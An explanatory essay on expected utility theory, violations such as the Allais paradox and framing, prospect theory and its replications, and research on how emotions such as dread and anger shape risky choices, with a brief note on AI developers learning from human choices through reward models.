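# Emotion and rational choice in human decisions, and human judgment as a benchmark for AI agents

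## What it means to choose rationally, and what an emotion is

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics and philosophy, describes how a person should choose when the results of each option are uncertain, given what they want and how likely they think each result is. Research on emotion developed largely apart from it. According to Lerner, Li and colleagues (2014) in *Emotion and Decision Making*, influential economic treatises of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries contained a good deal about emotion, but for most of the twentieth century it rarely appeared in economists' theories of decision, and the psychologists who criticised those theories concentrated on how people think. Researchers have since brought the two fields together, and now ask whether people decide by anything like formal optimisation (choosing the option that scores highest on a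 stated objective, given stated beliefs) and how emotion helps or harms their judgment. The answers also matter to AI developers, who train their systems on human choices and want them to act on human values.

### Expected utility

Utility is a number for how much a person wants an outcome. To find the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

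EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + … + pₙ × u(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes, the p's are their probabilities and u is the person's utility for each.

Suppose someone can have $1,000 for certain, or toss a coin for $2,000 on heads and nothing on tails. Both options are worth $1,000 on average. But if her utility is 0 for nothing, 70 for $1,000 and 100 for $2,000, the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 and the certain money has 70, so she should take the money. She should gamble only if the chance of winning is above 70%. According to *Choice Under Uncertainty*, Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli independently had the insight that a second $1,000 may be worth less than the first. The theory doesn't prescribe what people should want, so utilities can differ from person to person. A man who must repay $2,000 tomorrow might put the utility of $1,000 at only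 10, and he should toss the coin.

Utilities are usually inferred from preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose she can choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and the chance of Cardiff is raised until she no longer cares which she gets. If that happens at three quarters, Bangkok scores 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature scales, so Amsterdam could instead be 1 and Cardiff 5, which would put Bangkok at 4. For the same reason, nobody can compare two people's utilities without further assumptions. Two travellers might give identical answers about every lottery even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other only dislikes it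 less than the alternatives.

### The four axioms

All this takes for granted that people value lotteries by their expected utility. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four rules, or axioms, about preferences:

- Completeness: of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A.
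- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to them as B.
- Independence: if the person likes B at least as much as A, they still do so after someone mixes the same chance of a third thing, C, into both.

Each of these axioms can be disputed. Completeness requires a person to be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, and it is far from obvious that a rational person must be able to do this. Continuity guarantees that the traveller's break-even lottery exists, but many people object to it when one of the outcomes is death. They say they would accept no chance of dying, however small, for $10, yet they would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, which carries a small chance of being killed. A well-known defence of transitivity is the "money pump", a series of trades that leaves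 anyone who violates it poorer.

Independence is the most contested of the four axioms. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, reconstructs Paul Samuelson's argument for it roughly as follows. Someone who prefers a bicycle to a television must pick one before a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, she gets her pick, and if it lands tails, she gets a toaster. Her pick makes no difference if the coin lands tails, so she should still pick the bicycle. The argument is hard to fault in the abstract, but people still violate the axiom, and these violations helped prompt rival descriptions of choice such as prospect theory.

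Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on which the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Philosophers and economists call this result a representation theorem. "Coherent" preferences are those that obey formal rules like these axioms.

The theorem covers lotteries with known odds, which are rare outside casinos. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have good weather statistics, but she still has to judge how far they apply to today. Leonard Savage extended the result to such cases in 1954. He showed that if a person's preferences satisfy a longer list of axioms, one can derive from them a utility function that represents the person's desires and a probability function that represents their beliefs. An emotion could therefore affect a choice through either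 desires or beliefs. For example, fear may change how bad a fall seems or how likely it seems.

### Choosing as if

Under the theorem, someone who ranks lotteries by gut liking maximises expected utility as long as those likings satisfy the axioms, even without multiplying probabilities by utilities. The likings may be entirely emotional. A person who consistently avoids risk out of fear can be as coherent as one who consistently seeks it.

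In a 1948 passage that Starmer quotes, Milton Friedman and Savage granted that people do not "consult a wiggly utility curve before gambling or buying insurance". They hypothesized only that people behave as if they knew the odds and had compared expected utilities. They held that the only proper test of this hypothesis was whether it predicted choices well enough for the purpose at hand.

Four years later they went further and argued that the appeal of the axioms is indirect evidence that people follow them. I think Starmer is right to resist this step, because a person may sincerely accept a rule as one they would never deliberately break and still break it.

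The axioms are also hard to check by casual observation, because they concern consistency between choices. To catch someone violating transitivity, an observer has to see them choose between A and B, B and C, and A and C. This rarely happens in daily life, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

### Preference and choice

The word "preference" can be understood in two ways. Many economists work with revealed preference, which is identified from what a person actually chooses. On the strict version of this view, there is "no gap between what an agent chooses and what he prefers" (*Decision Theory and Rationality*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). Preferences are then automatically complete, since a person who must choose will choose something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that one option is better than another, which normally explains the choice but can differ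 from it. *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha, 2015) calls the first reading behaviouristic and the second mentalistic. Utilities merely represent preferences on the behaviouristic reading, but are psychologically real on the mentalistic one.

Emotional choices show how the two accounts of preference differ. Suppose a passenger panics at the gate and goes home. By the strict standard of revealed preference, she preferred not to fly. If preferences are judgments, she may have preferred to fly all along but failed to act on that preference.

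AI developers face the same ambiguity whenever they use choices as data. A language model is a program that learns to predict what comes next from a very large amount of text. It can then write, answer questions or, with suitable tools, carry out tasks. A reward is a number that scores what an AI system has done, and training adjusts the system so that it receives higher rewards. A reward model learns from human choices or ratings to supply these scores, so that people don't have to judge every output.

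### Three senses of "rational"

One thing people mean by rationality is coherence, which applies to intentions and beliefs as well as preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that this requires getting on their bike now, but doesn't intend to get on the bike. It also points out that an observer can spot the incoherence while knowing nothing about the person's situation. The observer doesn't need a view on whether the shopping is worth doing.

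In a second sense, rational people take effective means to their ends. Someone who decides to give up smoking but keeps buying cigarettes, an example from Way's *Instrumental Rationality*, is irrational in this sense. Failing to pursue something one merely desires need not be irrational. For example, a writer who wants both to finish a paper tonight and to see the last showing of a film has to give up one of them. This second sense overlaps with coherence, as the bike example shows. Many philosophers treat expected utility theory as a detailed account of it, in which the ends are whatever the person prefers and the best means is the option with the highest expected utility.

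The third sense of rationality is responsiveness to good reasons. Staking one's life savings on a horse race is irrational in this sense even if the gambler's preferences are consistent, because there are strong reasons against it. Nor is a choice rational in this sense just because it is an effective means to a goal. As Way observes, if a student intends to pass an exam and believes she can do so only by cheating, it does not follow that she ought to cheat. Defenders of this sense usually count only the reasons available to a person, so someone who eats fish contaminated with salmonella, without any sign of the contamination, has not been irrational.

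Some philosophers reserve the word "rational" for coherence, while Fogal and Worsnip, in *Which Reasons?*, defend the view that coherence and reasonableness are two deeply different kinds of rationality. The distinction matters for the study of emotion because even solid evidence of incoherence does not show that someone has ignored good reasons, and a perfectly coherent person may ignore many of them.

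### Affect, emotion and mood

Affect means feeling states that are good or bad to be in, including both emotions and moods. Lerner and colleagues define an emotion as a coordinated reaction to an event that bears on survival. The reaction includes changes in thought and in the body, facial or bodily expressions, a subjective feeling, and a tendency to act, for instance to approach or withdraw. A jolt of fear when an aircraft drops is an example. A mood, such as feeling low for a week, is more diffuse and lasting, and it needs no particular trigger.

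Research on decisions mainly distinguishes feelings by when they occur and by where they come from. Suppose a woman has to get to her brother's wedding, 600 miles away, and is deciding whether to fly or drive.

She imagines her regret if the long drive made her miss the ceremony, and her relief on stepping off the plane. These are anticipated emotions. Rick and Loewenstein (2008), in *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*, stress that such emotions are only thoughts about future feelings at the moment of choice. Immediate emotions are the ones she feels while choosing. Her dread of take-off is immediate and also integral, which means that the decision at hand causes it. She is also angry because she has just quarrelled with her landlord. That anger is immediate but incidental, because it comes from something unrelated to the trip.

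In practice, these kinds of emotion interact and occur together. Picturing how frightened she would be in mid-air can frighten her now, so an anticipated emotion produces an immediate one. She also feels the dread and the anger at once. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) note that researchers have seldom studied integral and incidental affect in combination.

Some kinds of emotion fit expected utility theory better than others. Anticipated emotions fit easily, since the utility of an outcome may reflect how the person expects to feel about it. Rick and Loewenstein give the example of choosing an Italian restaurant over a French one because one expects to be happier there. Integral emotions fit less well. The woman might learn from her dread how much she would hate the flight, but then she didn't fully know her own tastes, and economists usually assume that people do. Incidental emotions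 fit worst. The quarrel with the landlord changes nothing about either way of travelling, so if it changes her decision, something other than the consequences has determined her choice.

Whether an emotion is integral or incidental does not determine whether it is a good guide. Lerner and colleagues give fear of flying as an example of an integral emotion that misleads, because it makes people drive instead, although driving causes far more deaths per mile.

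A judgment is emotion-laden if it would have been different had the person felt differently when making it. A woman's decision to drive rather than fly is emotion-laden if she would have booked the flight on a calmer evening, whether or not driving was the wrong decision.

### Are people purely rational?

The question combines three others, which require different kinds of evidence. One is whether people obey the axioms. Experimenters test this by comparing a person's choices with one another, and they don't need to measure feelings to do so.

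To test whether emotion explains failures of rational choice, researchers have to change what people feel, or find people whose capacity for feeling is damaged, and see whether their choices change too. Emotion might not explain the failures even if they are common, since a perfectly calm person can misread a lottery or lose track of the odds. Strong feeling also need not produce any failure. For example, a person whose fear of flying is the same every time may rank her journeys with complete consistency.

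An experiment alone cannot settle whether the failures are mistakes, because the answer depends on which sense of "rational" is meant. An emotional choice can be a mistake without breaking any axiom. If the woman cares a lot about avoiding three hours of terror, driving to the wedding may be coherent and even an effective means to what she wants. If she cares most about arriving alive and knows the death rates, driving is a poor means to that end. If she has persuaded herself, against the evidence in front of her, that the plane is more dangerous, her preferences may be coherent and the mistake is in her belief.

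## How human choices depart from expected utility

### The Allais problem

The best-known violation of the axioms began as a thought experiment. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices, which researchers now usually put in dollars:

- A is $1 million for certain. B is an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- C is an 11% chance of $1 million and otherwise nothing. D is a 10% chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing.

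Many people choose A over B and D over C. Each answer makes sense on its own. Choosing A avoids any risk to a fortune, and if the likely result is nothing anyway, one percentage point of chance seems a small price for five times the money. But no set of utilities supports both answers. Let the utility of nothing be 0. Then someone who maximises expected utility and prefers A to B must have

u($1m) > 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.10 × u($5m), and so 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m).

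Preferring D to C requires exactly the reverse: 0.10 × u($5m) > 0.11 × u($1m).

The broken axiom is independence. This is easier to see if one of 100 numbered tickets decides the prize:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

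Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they give no reason to favour either option in a pair. They correspond to the toaster in Samuelson's argument. On the other eleven tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D, so someone who picks A should also pick C, and someone who picks B should also pick D.

How often people break the axiom depends heavily on the experiment. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". In a 1989 experiment with hypothetical prizes in the millions, 44% of 236 people chose A and D, the classic violation, while only 7% chose B and C, the opposite one. But when another team paid real money with a top prize of about $28, 92% of 74 students obeyed the axiom.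 Across all the experiments with real money, Blavatskyy and colleagues found the opposite violation slightly more often than the classic one. The classic violation was also about 13 percentage points more likely when experimenters presented the options as plain probabilities than when they presented them as frequencies or as lotteries in stages.

Experiments with real money have mostly used small prizes, so it is hard to tell whether people behave differently because the money is real or because there is so little of it. In *How Real is Hypothetical?*, Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) separated these explanations in an experiment with students in Nairobi. Some played for real prizes of up to 50,000 Kenyan shillings, roughly $400 or four to five months' income for a typical participant, and others for prizes a hundredth of that size. Violations of expected utility became more common as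 the stakes rose. Choices with imaginary large prizes also predicted choices with real large prizes better than choices with real small prizes did. These results support Allais, who deliberately used enormous sums because he thought certainty mattered most when a prize was large relative to a person's wealth.

The direction in which people violate independence also depends on the probabilities. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, asked 2,102 people how large a prize would make them indifferent between two options, using 20 combinations of probabilities. They found the classic effect near Allais's original numbers, but it shrank as the larger prize became less likely and eventually reversed. A general preference for certainty would not produce that reversal.

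### Framing

The options in the Allais problem differ in substance, but a change of wording alone can also change people's choices. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who developed prospect theory, showed this in 1981 by asking people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose to save 200 for certain. Another group read that 400 people would die under the certain programme, while the gamble offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In that group, 78% chose the gamble, although the programmes were the same.

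The four axioms implicitly assume that a person ranks outcomes and probabilities the same way however they are described. Framing effects undermine that assumption.

The effect has replicated well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) reports that the first Many Labs project tested 13 psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. That project included the disease problem and found the effect at a little over half its original size. For the second project, Klein and colleagues used another problem from the 1981 article, about whether people would travel to another shop to save the same few dollars on a cheap item or an expensive one. That effect also replicated, though 13 of the project's 28 findings did not.

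Incomplete descriptions cannot fully explain the framing effect. A common objection is that "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, so a sensible reader might take it to mean that at least 200 will live. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, still found the effect after removing this difference in completeness.

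### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 and revised it in 1992. It differs from standard expected utility theory in two ways. People value gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually their present position, and not their total wealth. They also weight outcomes by a distorted version of the probabilities. The prospect-theory value curve is

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ × (−x)^β for losses,

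and the weight on a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

For a gamble with one gain and one loss, the total value is the weighted value of the gain plus the weighted value of the loss.

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers from the choices of 25 graduate students. The median values were 0.88 for α and β, 2.25 for λ, and 0.61 for γ with gains and 0.69 with losses. Because the exponents α and β are below 1, each additional dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. This tends to make people cautious about gains and willing to gamble to avoid losses, as in the disease problem. The parameter λ measures loss aversion, and a value of 2.25 means that a $100 loss counts 2.25 times as much as a $100 gain. The weighting function inflates small probabilities and deflates large ones. With these numbers, a 1% chance of a gain counts as about 5.5% and a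 99% chance as about 91%, so people place a high value on moving from near-certainty to certainty.

Now take a coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100. It is worth $25 on average, but most people in laboratory experiments refuse it. The gain has a value of 150^0.88 = 82.2. The loss has a value of −2.25 × 100^0.88 = −129.5. A probability of one half has a weight of 0.421 for the gain and 0.454 for the loss, so

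V = 0.421 × 82.2 − 0.454 × 129.5 = 34.6 − 58.8 = −24.2.

The value of refusing is 0, so the person refuses. The prize would have to be about $274 before she accepted.

Turning down this one gamble does not break an axiom, because an expected-utility maximiser whose utility for money flattens quickly enough would refuse it too. But the economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that someone who maximises expected utility over total wealth, and who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth, must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount at all. Hardly anyone is that cautious, which is a strong reason to think that people judge small gambles as gains and losses rather than by their effect on total wealth.

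Prospect theory can also explain the Allais answers, but not with all of the 1992 parameter estimates. According to a condition that Gneezy and colleagues derive, a person with the 1992 probability weights chooses A and D if they value $5 million about 1.05 to 1.47 times as much as $1 million. With the exponent of 0.88, the ratio is 4.1, and the person would choose B. The value curve therefore has to flatten for very large sums, which fits the finding that the violations increase with the stakes.

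### How well the theory has held up

Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision Under Risk*, asked 4,098 people in 19 countries the questions from the 1979 article. The original results held for 94% of the questions, though they were often weaker. The replication is good evidence that people in different countries answer such questions in similar ways. It is weaker evidence about how they behave when they can lose real money, because, like the original, it used imaginary money.

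Estimates of loss aversion vary more. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and got a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. Earlier meta-analyses gave lower estimates. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists 1.31 from 17 studies of financial gambles, and 1.49 and 1.73 from studies of consumer choice. If the other 1992 numbers stay the same, a person with a λ of 1.955 clearly refuses the $150 coin flip, but a person with a λ of 1.31 barely accepts it.

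Most of the early evidence also came from students. Wang, Camerer and colleagues (2024) measured loss aversion in three representative surveys of the US population, with 3,000 people in total. About half were "loss tolerant", meaning they accepted gambles that would lose money on average. Earlier studies had found that 70% to 90% of people were loss-averse. The average λ may therefore hide a roughly even split in the population.

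*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) gathered 812 estimates of prospect theory's other parameters from 166 papers. The averages had the expected shapes, though the average curve for gains bends more than Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curve, with an exponent of about 0.67 rather than 0.88. But the estimates differed greatly between studies, and the best predictor of the result was how the experimenters had asked the question. People seemed less sensitive to probabilities when they worked through a list of choices than when they made one choice at a time. This suggests that the estimates don't simply measure stable tastes, since those shouldn't depend on the method of asking.

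Stewart, Reimers and Harris had raised a similar worry in 2015, when they found that the fitted utility curves depended on which amounts people saw. In one of their experiments, the prizes ranged from £10 to £500 for both groups, but the amounts in between were mostly small for one group and mostly large for the other. The curves fitted to the two groups' choices had different shapes. One explanation is that people judge an amount by its rank among the amounts on offer, so £200 seems large beside £10, £20, £50 and £100, but middling beside £100, £300 and £400.

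In *Re-examining how utility and weighting functions get their shapes*, Alempaki, Canic and colleagues ran 14 new experiments and found the shift again. But it also appeared in experiments designed so that ranking could not produce it, and it disappeared when they compared people's choices directly, without fitting a curve. In simulations, they could produce the shift by fitting a slightly wrong model to the choices. The shift is therefore reproducible, but it may result more from curve-fitting than from how people choose.

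### Taking away the risk

Tversky and Kahneman calculated λ from choices, and nobody had measured any pain. These patterns could still reflect emotions, with λ measuring the pain of losing and people choosing the sure million because they dread drawing ticket 1. One way to test this interpretation is to remove the risk, and with it anything to dread, and see whether the pattern goes away.

*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) compared how people value a lottery and a riskless version of it, using sets of 100 boxes. In one task, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 held nothing. The lottery paid the contents of one box drawn at random. The riskless version, which Oprea calls a "deterministic mirror", paid the average of all the boxes, $22.50. Participants valued each version by choosing between it and a series of fixed dollar amounts. Because the mirror carried no risk,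 a participant's attitude to risk could not justify valuing it at anything other than $22.50.

With lotteries, people overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones, and did the reverse with losses, as prospect theory predicts. The pattern was 97% as strong with mirrors. Apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong with mirrors, even though those mirrors carried no risk of loss. People who deviated more with lotteries also deviated more with mirrors (a correlation of 0.62). If attitudes to risk were the only cause, people would show the pattern with lotteries alone, but only 14% of participants did. Oprea concluded that much of the pattern comes from the difficulty of working out what a complicated option is worth.

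Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, replied that the participants were confused. Three quarters of them had made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median person valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn added that 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of it, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Confusion can also produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Someone who answers at random on a scale from $0 to $25 will give about $12.50 on average, which greatly overvalues boxes worth $2.50 and undervalues boxes worth $22.50 by just as much.

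Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, pointed out that the comprehension questions were meant to train people, and that mistakes became rarer as the training went on. He also showed that the pattern remains among people who made no mistakes when measured by the mean rather than the median. This is only a partial answer, because a few careless people can shift a mean in the direction the critics describe. His better point is that deviations with mirrors and lotteries remain strongly correlated even among people who made no mistakes.

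Asking people to choose between two options avoids the problem of answers drifting to the middle of a scale, but the results of such experiments conflict. Wu found large differences between lotteries and mirrors, while Vieider, in an experiment that Oprea cites, found almost none. The evidence on who shows the patterns is also somewhat mixed. Oprea found them weaker among people with more mathematical training, as one would expect if they were mistakes, but Wang, Camerer and colleagues found loss aversion more common among people with high cognitive ability.

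The evidence so far suggests that complexity explains part of the pattern, but it is unclear how large a part. Oprea does not reject prospect theory as a description of what people do. Even if his critics are right, that would not show that emotion is responsible. If people treat lotteries differently from mirrors, then risk affects their choices, but this could be because they perceive probabilities imperfectly or follow a rule of thumb, without feeling any fear.

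### Noise and uncertainty

People also make slips, and these can look like a systematic violation. In Kahneman and Tversky's famous version of another Allais problem, people choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The second pair is the same as the first, except that each chance of winning is a quarter as large. By the independence axiom, anyone who takes the certain $3,000 should also take the 25% chance of $3,000.

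Suppose everyone prefers the $3,000 option both times but makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. Under a standard logistic model of these mistakes, if 88% of people choose the certain $3,000, only about 62% will choose the 25% chance of it. About a third of people will then choose the certain $3,000 but reject the 25% chance of it, which seems to show a preference for certainty, and only 7% will do the opposite. This imbalance would look like a systematic violation of expected utility, even though everyone's preferences are consistent with it.

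This objection applies less to the problem involving millions, because the difference in expected utility between the options is the same in both choices. Noise would have to affect the two choices differently to produce the usual answers. McGranaghan and colleagues used valuations to reduce biases from noise and still found violations, so noise probably doesn't explain all of them.

Noise may also affect how people perceive an option. Someone with only a rough sense of what a 10% chance amounts to may sensibly shade her estimate towards a middling value, and she will then act as if she overweights small probabilities. Imai and colleagues review several studies of this idea. In one, Enke and Graeber found that people who reported more "cognitive uncertainty", roughly how unsure they were of their own valuation, were less sensitive to probabilities. In another, Oprea and Vieider showed people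 sample draws from lotteries whose odds they already knew. The draws contained no new information, but the insensitivity disappeared. This is easier to explain if the insensitivity came from a vague grasp of the odds than if it came from a strong feeling about risk.

Theorists have built such difficulties into formal models. Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, start with expected utility and subtract a cost that depends on the structure of the lottery and not on the size of its prizes:

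V = expected utility − cost of complexity.

In one version, the amount subtracted from an option's utility depends only on its number of possible results, which is enough to produce the Allais answers. If the utility of nothing is 0, of $1 million is 10 and of $5 million is 11.5, expected utility alone narrowly favors B over A (10.05 to 10) and D over C (1.15 to 1.10). Subtracting 0.1 from options with two possible results and 0.2 from options with three lowers C and D equally, so D still wins. But B has three possible results and falls to 9.85, while A has only one and stays at 10. The person therefore chooses A and D, even though the calculation includes no term for fear or regret.

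A choice that breaks an axiom is therefore not in itself evidence for or against a role for emotion. People might value complex options less because evaluating them takes mental effort, or because they feel uneasy buying something they don't quite understand. Both explanations could predict identical choices, so telling them apart takes more direct evidence on feelings, for instance from patients with damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear.

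## How feelings change a choice

Researchers who measure people's feelings or try to change them have proposed several ways a feeling might alter a decision. Three of these proposals have guided much of the work, and all three can be illustrated by the woman deciding whether to fly or drive to her brother's wedding.

According to the affect heuristic, the thought of flying gives her one overall bad feeling, and she relies on that feeling to judge both how dangerous and how useful planes are. According to the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, she may know that flying is safer and still drive, because her dread affects her behaviour directly. According to the appraisal-tendency framework, the effect depends on which unpleasant emotion she feels. Anger left over from the quarrel with her landlord would make her more optimistic about the journey, while fear would make her more pessimistic, even if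 the fear had nothing to do with travel.

### The affect heuristic

People who think a technology is risky tend to think it has few benefits. This puzzled researchers in the 1970s, because risky technologies usually have large benefits. Societies rarely tolerate something both dangerous and useless. In 1994 Alhakami and Slovic found that the link in people's minds depended on how they felt about the technology in general. In 2000 Finucane, Slovic and colleagues proposed that people use this overall feeling as a shortcut, because it is easier than weighing the pros and cons. They found that the link became stronger when people had to answer quickly.

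They then tested whether the link was causal. If one feeling lies behind both judgments, information about risk alone should also change what people think about benefits. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, then rated them again after reading a short text about each that described either its risk or its benefit as high or low. For example, one text described the benefit of natural gas as low because gas can't replace electricity for lighting or running motors. Across the twelve combinations of text and technology, the two ratings tended to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.74.

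Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They obtained correlations of −0.87 and −0.84. These look enormous, but each comes from only twelve data points, one for each combination, and reveals little about how closely an individual's two judgments go together. The average changes are more informative:

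| What the text described | Predicted effect on the other rating | Average change on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk rises | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. The spillover was fairly large, a little under half the texts' effect on the rating they addressed. The exception was the texts describing low benefit. Participants believed them, since they rated the benefits lower after reading, but did not see the technologies as riskier. News that something is useless may not provoke much feeling, or participants may have known that useless technologies are seldom dangerous.

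The causal link between the two judgments is therefore well supported, but it is less clear that feelings produce it. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither they nor Finucane's team showed that the text affected the second rating by changing participants' feelings. Participants might simply understand "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". They might also infer, for instance, that engineers who can run a plant safely can also run it well. Efendic and colleagues mention more recent work in which prompting people to recall examples affected their risk judgments more than changing their feelings did.

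Evidence on mood doesn't settle the matter either. An earlier experiment found a stronger link between the two judgments after putting people in a bad mood, as one would expect if they were relying on their feelings. Efendic and colleagues measured their American participants' existing mood and found a slightly stronger link among those who felt good. Few of these participants were in a bad mood, so the two results may not conflict.

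### Risk as feelings

The affect heuristic describes how feelings enter a judgment. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) focuses more on cases where feelings and judgments disagree. It quotes an anxiety researcher who says that people with phobias are often "well aware that there is little or nothing to fear". Many people without phobias also strongly fear public speaking, even though they recognise that it isn't so terrible.

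According to Loewenstein and colleagues, a person facing a risk assesses the possible outcomes and how likely they are, much as expected utility theory supposes, but also has an immediate emotional reaction, such as dread. The assessment and the emotion affect each other, since believing that something is dangerous is frightening, and frightened people tend to see more danger. But emotions also depend on things that are not part of the assessment, including how vividly the person can picture the outcome, how soon it might happen and what mood they were in beforehand. Probabilities affect emotions too, but not in the way they would affect a calculation. The emotion and the assessment can therefore favor different actions, and Loewenstein and colleagues argue that people often then act on the emotion. For example, a driver who skids on ice may slam on the brakes when she ought to steer into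 the skid.

A person can weigh the regret she expects to feel against the other consequences of a choice, but dread she feels while choosing may push her towards an option she considers worse.

To test the hypothesis, researchers therefore have to compare what people believe about a risk with what they do about it, not just collect risk ratings. The article by Loewenstein and colleagues reviews earlier findings from clinical psychology, physiology and other fields rather than reporting an experiment of this kind, so it has no single result to replicate. The clinical cases are strong evidence that fear can overrule a person's judgment, but they don't show how often this happens when someone without a phobia chooses a pension or a medicine.

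If people react mainly to the thought of an outcome, their feelings should be nearly as strong when the outcome is unlikely as when it is almost certain. They should therefore pay less attention to probabilities when outcomes provoke emotion. This part of the hypothesis is easier to test in ordinary choices.

### Kisses, shocks and side effects

Rottenstreich and Hsee tested this prediction in 2001, in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked students to imagine choosing between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When both were certain, 30% chose the kiss, but when each had only a 1% chance, 65% did. Under the independence axiom, the share should have stayed the same. Their explanation was that even a small chance of a kiss is exciting in a way that a small chance of $50 is not.

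The pattern was similar for unpleasant outcomes. The median participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance of one. For a $20 loss, the medians were $1 and $18.

The kiss result has not replicated. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt, by Klein and colleagues as part of Many Labs 2. They found a small effect in the opposite direction, with people slightly less keen on the kiss when it was uncertain (d = −0.08, 95% interval −0.13 to −0.03). Cohen's d expresses the difference between two groups as a fraction of the usual spread between people, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small. If half of people chose the kiss when it was certain, an effect of this size would mean that about 47% chose it when it was uncertain, far from the original jump from 30% to 65%. The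 catalogue lists no replication of the shock experiment.

Better evidence comes from research on medicines. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, first asked people how much they would pay to avoid various side effects. Participants then chose between pairs of drugs that might cause these side effects, and between pairs of lotteries in which they might lose the amounts they had named, with the same probabilities as the side effects. Someone who considers a side effect as bad as losing the amount they named should make the same choice in both versions.

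Suppose a man would pay $20 to avoid insomnia and $100 to avoid memory loss. One drug has a 60% chance of causing insomnia, and the other has a 10% chance of causing memory loss. The expected losses are 0.6 × $20 = $12 and 0.1 × $100 = $10, so the second drug is slightly better. But he might look only at the worst thing each drug could do, and take the first drug because insomnia is less bad than memory loss. This rule, which psychologists call "minimax", ignores probabilities, so he would still take the first drug even if the chance of memory loss were one in a million.

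Pachur and colleagues found that people often chose differently in the two versions, a difference they named the affect gap. Minimax described many of the drug choices well, while choices about money were closer to those that minimize expected loss. When participants had to uncover information on a screen piece by piece, they also looked at the probabilities less when choosing between drugs. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on fitting a curve to choices. Prospect theory can fit choices that neglect probabilities if its weighting function is flat enough, but it doesn't describe what people look at.

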